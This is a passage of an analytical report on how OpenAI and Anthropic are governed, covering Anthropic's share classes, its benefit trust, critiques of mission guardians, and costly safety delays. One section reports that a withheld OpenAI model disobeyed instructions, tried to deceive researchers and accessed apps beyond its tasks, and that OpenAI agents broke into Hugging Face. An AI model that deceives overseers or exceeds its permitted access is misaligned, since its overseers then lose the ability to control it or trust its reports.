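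The Foundation could remove most of this conflict by selling its ordinary shares, because the Class N stock would still let it appoint the board. It could put the proceeds into investments that don't depend on OpenAI and keep funding medical research. A stock-market listing would make a sale much easier. But by selling its 26%, the Foundation would lose votes that help protect its directors. Other investors could then dismiss a director with 67% of their shares, instead of the 90% they need now.

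## Anthropic: control shared by a trust, founders and employees

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and owns about a quarter of the company, so it gains whenever the business it supervises grows. Anthropic separates these roles. A trust with no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's directors, the company's seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes, and employees vote on a few matters. Anthropic added the trust because the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests but aren't accountable to the public.

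### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, lists five classes of common stock. Only Class A trades on the stock exchange.

| Class | Who holds it | What it elects or decides | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | A share of profits |
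| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also the Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Nothing |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | Nothing |
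| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | Nothing |

The founders together own about 9% of Anthropic, but they win every general vote when they agree. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce their voting power, because their single share always counts for 50.1% of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

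Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Investors don't seem to have suffered, since such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. That may be because founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes. Anthropic's founders are unusual in letting somebody else choose most of the board.

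The founders also have unusually small stakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* relays a report that Dario Amodei's stake is among the smallest of any founder-CEO who took a company public in recent decades. Each founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes.

This could be good for users. In the earlier example of a profitable feature that harms users, Amodei would reject the feature only if he valued a stranger's dollar at 2.6 cents or more. If he had already given away 80% of his shares, he would reject it at half a cent. He would have the same vote but much less money to lose by using it to benefit other people, although he might still want the shares he gave to charity to rise in value.

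### The trustees

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October.

None of the trustees is known for studying how chatbots affect people. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus line by line, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. But Shah has relevant experience as a former managing director of GiveWell, which tries to measure how much good charities do. A trustee with that background could at least ask Anthropic how it knows that Claude leaves its users better off.

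The trustees choose fellow trustees by majority vote. Zinner found in the final prospectus that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before they appoint anyone, they must tell the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Stock exchange rules would normally keep an executive off that committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. The exemption lets Amodei hear in advance about people who might supervise her.

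Trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity, according to Anthropic (2026), but they can take a job at the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar may have been a strict trustee until his last day, but a trustee who hopes to be hired has a large financial reason to stay on good terms with the executives, because the average employee had about $44 million in equity at the listing. Anthropic could remove most of that incentive by making former trustees wait several years before working there.

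Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees. Those trustees and their successors have chosen every trustee since, so the founders' influence could last for decades or fade after a few appointments.

The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, but the company states in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain key actions by the board, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside lawyers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026),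 an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that under the charter in force shortly before the listing, these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model and selling a majority of the shares.

### A profitable launch that the trustees oppose

Suppose Anthropic develops a companion version of Claude that would add about $2 billion, or 3%, to its annual revenue. Internal tests suggest that lonely people who use it see their friends less often. Executives want to launch it anyway, but all four trustees think it would do harm.

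The trustees might not find out about a new product in time. It isn't a transfer of a model or a sale of the company, so those notice rules wouldn't obviously cover it. If the trustees do find out, they can advise the executives to drop the product, but the executives can decline.

The board could stop the launch, and the trust's four directors have enough votes to do it if they agree. But the trustees can't order them to. Directors owe their duties to the company, and under the law on public benefit corporations they could weigh the lonely users against the revenue and sincerely choose the revenue. They may not even get to vote, since Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule that sends decisions about risky releases to the board. Two directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, sit on a safety and risk committee,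 so they would be the natural people to request the test results.

If the directors approved the launch, the trust could replace them. The new directors could then withdraw the product and dismiss Dario Amodei if he refused to cooperate. That explains why Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. But using this power would be slow and drastic. The trustees would have to find new directors and perhaps start a public fight over one product that might by then have millions of users attached to it.

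The trust also needs to fill all four of its seats to keep its majority. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. For more than four months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust had no majority. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly over the companion.

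The trust may not be able to fill that seat on its own. Zinner notes that one of its four seats needs an additional approval. If the trustees and whoever gives that approval can't agree on a candidate, the trust could again have only three directors.

The founders' general vote can't remove the trust's directors, and holders of Class A shares can't force or prevent the launch. Users have no vote, but they can refuse to use the companion or complain publicly in the hope that a director notices.

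### Whether employee votes help users

Employees don't vote on launches. Their Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. More importantly, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If the same vote supplies the additional approval for the trust's fourth director, employees would settle a dispute over that director.

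In the companion example, if the trust installed directors who opposed the launch, the founders could ask employees to help overrule the trust. If employees expected this to raise the share price by 5%, the average employee would expect to gain about $2.2 million and would not personally know the lonely users.

OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in November 2023. Anthropic's employees would find that threat harder to carry out, because about $85 billion of their stock had not yet vested when the company listed, and a rival would struggle to replace it. A vote would let them defeat a board without giving up their jobs or unvested stock.

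There are good reasons to expect better of employees, though. One vote among some 5,300 rarely decides anything, so an employee who votes to protect users gives up almost no expected money. She can vote her conscience even if she couldn't afford to resign. She may also know the product well enough to notice when an executive exaggerates its benefits. These advantages depend on a secret ballot. OpenAI's staff signed a letter that their colleagues and future managers could read, and some may have signed because everyone around them had.

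Employee votes are most useful to users as a veto. If the founders need the staff's agreement to overrule the trust, employees who have confidence in the trustees can protect them by voting no. That is better for users than letting the founders act alone. It would be better still if the founders also needed agreement from someone who owned no shares, such as a panel of users or outside experts.

### If the founders disagree or leave

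The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of those who remain decides how to use the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes also count for it, and it passes.

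The Class F share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. If four of the seven founders left, the share would still exist, and two of the remaining three could direct 50.1% of the general vote. Those two could be the Amodei siblings.

After Class F ends, ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The trust will still choose the other four, since Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will be divided into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Most large American companies have given up this system because it makes directors slower to respond to shareholders. An activist investor who wanted Claude to carry advertising would need years to replace even the directors that shareholders elect.

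The trustees will then matter much more than they do now, and nobody outside the trust will choose them. Careful trustees could protect users for a long time by appointing careful successors, but a majority of three careless ones could just as easily appoint people like themselves.

### Who can change or end the trust

When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Later reports put the threshold at 85%. Those reports and the analysis by loops all predate the new charter. In the autumn charter, loops found no provision that let shareholders override the trust. That charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes consented. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which loops presumed contained another way to dissolve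 the trust.

If Mowshowitz is right, the most credible threat to the trust since the listing has come from the founders and employees acting together. Stokel-Walker likewise writes that changing the structure needs substantial agreement among several parties. Public investors can't change it through the general vote, because they hold less than half of that vote. Even if the old 85% threshold still applied to the general vote, the founders would have to approve any change and would also need about 70% of the Class A votes.

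Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, which would leave them as much discretion as the directors of any other public benefit corporation have.

The trustees can also break their own rules, and only a narrow group can take them to court for it. Under the trust agreement as first designed, the company could enforce the rules, and so could shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough, but someone harmed by Claude could not.

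### The case for a guardian that investors can remove

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who thinks OpenAI's directors made their company less safe, has developed that criticism into a general argument with his co-author Reiter. They use the term "mission guardians" for bodies, such as Anthropic's trust, that have legal power to overrule investors or managers in the name of a company's mission. According to Fortune (2026), they argue that guardians at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's hurt investors and damaged the mission they were supposed to protect.

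Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The sale agreement gave an independent board authority over the brand's social mission, and Unilever could not replace most of the board's members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies. Several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever.

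The next year Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream in the West Bank. The independent board sued, failed to get an early court order against the sale, and settled. In late 2025 the brand's new parent company, Magnum, introduced rules that made the board's chair ineligible to serve. Unilever had lost investors and money because of the guardians, but they hadn't stopped the ice cream sales in the West Bank and ended up with less influence than before.

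Fried and Reiter prefer a guardian that investors can remove. One reason to agree is that a guardian with a secure position can be reckless, since other people bear the consequences of its mistakes. Owners who can't remove it will also look for a way around it, as Unilever did. A removable guardian has to choose which decisions to contest and explain why. OpenAI's directors might have prepared their case better in 2023 if they had needed to keep investors' confidence.

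Investors might also accept lower returns from a company whose guardian they can remove. A lab with cheaper capital would have less need to raise revenue at its users' expense.

But both cases also suggest the opposite, that the guardians had too little power rather than too much. Ben & Jerry's board had authority over the mission, but Unilever ran the business and could sell part of it. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but Microsoft controlled the company's computers and was ready to hire its staff. Each guardian lost to someone who controlled something it needed. Two famous failures also can't show how often guardians fail, because successes are harder to see. If an executive decides not to propose a harmful product because the trust exists, nobody outside Anthropic will hear about it.

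Investors' power to remove a guardian also endangers users most when the most money is at stake. Suppose a harmful launch would raise Anthropic's value by 10%, or $150 billion. The guardian would have to persuade investors to give up that gain, and it might decide not to try.

### The criticism that the trust is weak

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the listing, argues that the trust's job of acting against people with enormous financial interests is hard even if everyone who designed it meant well. The post warns that an unpublished agreement could leave the trustees with little practical power, and cites OpenAI as an example of how far real power in an AI company can differ from what is on paper. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, another forum post, calls the trust and board weak, opaque and open to influence from investors, and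 argues that fundraising and competition shape Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

The new share structure addresses part of this criticism, because investors have little power to remove a trustee by voting. They can still influence Anthropic through supply contracts and its need for future capital.

Roberto Tallarita raised a broader objection after OpenAI's crisis, arguing in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that even creative corporate structures would struggle to contain the profit motive. In November he discussed Anthropic's prospectus on a Lawfare podcast. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026) lists what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit as one of the topics discussed.

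In earlier work, Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors neglect groups other than shareholders partly because shareholders elect them, which gives some support to Anthropic's design. Anthropic's trust changes who elects four of the directors, so those four have less to fear from disappointed investors. The trust doesn't change the pay of executives and staff, who own shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars and make most of the decisions that affect users.

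Anthropic's trust therefore doesn't fully satisfy either side. Fried and Reiter want investors to be able to remove a guardian, which Anthropic's investors can't do. The forum critics want a guardian that can withstand people with a large financial interest, but Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to defeat the trust. The trust protects users well from a hostile takeover or an impatient fund manager, but much less from a popular product that Anthropic's own leaders and staff want to sell. Such a product is the more likely way for a chatbot company to harm its users.

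### The Public Benefit Fund

The Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of Anthropic's shares, is separate from the trust. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers when it announced the fund on 18 October 2026. The fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20% of the company's shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

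The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it ultimately answers to Anthropic's board. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. The trustees can influence it through the directors they elect, but they can't run it themselves. The fund's shares carry no ordinary vote, so it can't act as a check on the company. At OpenAI, by contrast, the foundation that gives money away also appoints the company's board.

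Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this form over an ordinary charity because this form allows different kinds of giving. A charity couldn't so easily pay large groups of people directly. But a charity must use its money for charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can intervene if it doesn't. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but the promise still allows gifts that improve the company's reputation.

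The fund may also grow faster than the company. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline, the board can add another 2% of the shares. If the baseline were the listing price, a 50% rise would increase the original stake from about $70 billion to $105 billion, and the extra shares would bring the total to about $148 billion. A director who wanted to help displaced workers would have a further reason to favour growth.

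## What the companies have given up for safety or for users

A company's choice to give up something valuable is better evidence that its mission affects what it does than a trust or a charter, which may change nothing. To judge such a choice, an outsider needs to know what the company gave up, who decided, whether outside pressure explains the decision, and whether the decision lasted.

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Anthropic presumably lost sales, but the loss is not evidence of the company's priorities because it had no choice.

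### Models held back from customers

Anthropic had what it calls Mythos-class models in February 2026 but chose not to make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few organisations building defences against cyberattacks. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), in October Dario Amodei included this delay in a list of nine safety decisions that had cost the company money. Amodei thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

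Anthropic kept growing despite the sacrifice. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $60 billion by September, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026).

Amodei's list also includes support for California's SB 53, strict safeguards against biological weapons, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. Some also helped the company. For example, the export controls it supports make it harder for Chinese rivals to get chips. The biological safeguards are better evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, because it has kept them even though competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against it.

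In September, OpenAI dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision the company confirmed, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to the Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

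Holding the model back probably cost OpenAI a month or two of extra sales. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models the week before, so it had new products to sell, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A safety motive is also hard to separate from a commercial one. Businesses bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, and few of them would want an agent that lies to them and opens apps without permission. The company was also under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Still, it could have launched the model and promised to fix it later, as it had done with the flattering HH version of ChatGPT.

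### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise in writing not to use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to list the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic kept its demand and lost a $200 million contract, 虎嗅网 reports.

Even if all of that money had arrived in one year, it would have been only about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The threat could have cost the company much more, because business contracts provide about 80% of its revenue, and companies that work for the Pentagon might have stopped using Claude if the government had called it a risk.

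This is the clearest case of a company giving something up for a principle, because Anthropic was under outside pressure to sign and could have avoided the dispute by doing so. The refusal may have helped it recruit staff and win customers who dislike surveillance, but its leaders couldn't have known that those gains would make up for the loss. The refusal also protected people who might never use Claude, such as someone whose messages the government wanted to search.

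### The six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

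Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model. The company is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from its model-building teams to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

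If the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20%, or $13.6 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in sales. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At the listing price, a rise of that size adds about $105 billion to the company's value and $3 million to the average employee's equity. Investors may have been reacting not to the delay but to rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

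Outside pressure was strong too. More than 100 people had protested at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing, and Democrats who wanted to regulate AI had just won control of the House of Representatives. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and needed the computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were fake. That is some reassurance, though an employee who did might have little legal protection.

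A delay is harder for a company that is short of money. Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch. At its 2026 rate, OpenAI would burn about $11 billion in 90 days, more than half of the funding round it was struggling to close in December. Anthropic had well over ten times that amount available after its listing, so it has shown that it will delay a model when it can easily afford to.

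### How much time the delays buy

A delay can be expensive for a company but do little to slow dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much later powerful AI would arrive under several measures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how such a waiting period would affect the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

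| Measure | Estimated median delay (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, if the wait is 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

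The pretraining delay postpones new capabilities so little because Anthropic's staff can keep improving the models they already have and designing the next one. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The estimate also measures only the delay in new capabilities. The benefit could be much larger if Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its model from theft.

The wait before using a new model for AI research limits recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. A two-week wait can delay progress by more than two weeks because each generation starts later and then helps to build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The larger estimates of the delay assume that the wait applies throughout a period of very rapid progress. They also all come from one quantitative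 model, so an error in it could affect them all.

The statistician Olle Häggström considers even the 14 days almost worthless. He earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h but needs to stop the car.

### Promises withdrawn

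Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the policy's third version, in February 2026. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the change in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, and that list prompted Amodei's list. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility.

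There is a reasonable case for flexibility. If a finding of serious risk automatically stops a model worth billions of dollars, the staff who write the risk report have a strong reason to choose the mildest wording they can defend. Under a looser rule, they can describe a danger frankly without stopping their colleagues' work. But the company can then continue with the model despite their warning.

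Under the new policy, Amodei and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessments and the plans based on them are adequate. The exception, Sharma explains, is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because other companies' models already create similar dangers. This gives the trustees a decision they don't have for most products. But they would have to disagree with the chief executive about whether the exception applies, and nobody outside the company might know that they had.

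Other labs have loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so publicly, and only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles, deleting a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the new principles by arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over closely related uses.

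All three changes give the companies more freedom to do what competitors do. This is what we would expect if competition had weakened the promises, but a company that had honestly changed its mind about the best policy might have made the same edits.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the commitment dropped in February. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

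Some of the signers want AI to advance faster, so they may have objected to Anthropic's warnings rather than its speed. But Anthropic's own figures support the charge that it is racing. Calvin lists the company's $500 billion in compute deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI development work. Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and predate his call for a slowdown.

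The best defence of Anthropic is that a company that stops alone loses its place to less careful competitors. Amodei adds that a lab at the frontier can lead others to adopt better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the measure.

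The defence depends on several premises:

1. The other labs would continue at full speed.
2. They would be less careful than Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel its advantage in care.
4. Anthropic has to be at or near the front to influence the others.

The first is plausible but not certain. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, Parekh writes. Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA sells the chips, had already objected. But companies give up nothing by agreeing to a joint slowdown until one of them has to start. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress. The day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind attributed the gains in its newest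 Gemini model to self-improvement, according to Constantin.

A commenter on LessWrong offered rough numbers for the second premise. Suppose powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if another lab does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 67% if it stays in the race and 60% if it quits, so quitting looks like a mistake.

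But racing then has an advantage of only about 7 percentage points, and only if the third premise holds. With one fewer strong rival, the remaining labs might take more time and test more carefully. If that raised their chance of success from 60% to more than 67%, Anthropic would do more good by leaving. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody knows how large the effect is, and people at Anthropic have a financial incentive to think it is small, because employees hold about $232.5 billion in equity.

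Amodei weakens the fourth premise in a footnote to his essay, where he writes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic had earlier said that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also criticized the company for this comment, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled that better. If a company in second place can still influence others, Anthropic could slow down considerably without abandoning its strategy.

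The defence also assumes that stopping would be permanent. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research soon, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as it safely can if the talks fail. One company could similarly pause for a fixed period and challenge its rivals to match it. Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and leading American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead would allow a pause of several weeks, but probably not the years Lifland thinks are necessary.

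A lab that can't afford to stop alone should at least work hard for a law that would slow everyone. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In the autumn a draft bill it had given to Congress leaked, and critics objected that the bill would override much of state law and make it very difficult for the government to block a dangerous model. By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wanted the government to be able to block the training and release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Such a law would remove Anthropic's best excuse for continuing, which is that it can't afford to stop alone.

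### Giving up usage for ordinary users

The delays and the arms dispute concern catastrophes, hacking and war, so they don't show that a company would accept less use of its chatbot to help lonely or dependent users. Making a chatbot less absorbing may also reduce revenue permanently, whereas a delay postpones it. If such a change cut revenue by 2%, a company of Anthropic's size would lose about $1.4 billion every year, compared with a one-time loss of $1.6 billion in the example of the six-week delay.

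Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads benefits ordinary users but costs the company little. Social media companies offer better evidence of what happens when a product change reduces use. In late 2017 Facebook began showing fewer viral videos, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that this had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. In January 2018 he announced a larger change to prioritise posts from friends and family and warned that usage would fall further. Facebook's shares fell about 4.5% the next day.

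Zuckerberg could accept that loss because he controlled most of the shareholder votes. He was also under heavy criticism for Facebook's role in the 2016 American election, so outside pressure may explain much of the decision. It is also unclear whether users benefited, since internal research that leaked in 2021 suggested that the new system had rewarded angry posts.

Some protections barely reduce use. In 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, which they could bypass by entering a code. Internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024 showed that the limit had cut their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. These may help some people, but users who can dismiss them with a tap may carry on much as before.

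Companies can give up more when they set age limits. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It said they made up less than 10% of its users, which is still a large group for a company that depends on engagement. But families had sued it over the deaths of teenagers, and senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors, so it might soon have had to act anyway.

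GPT-5 is still the most informative case from a frontier developer. OpenAI made the model less flattering than GPT-4o, but about two months after launching it, the company set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%.
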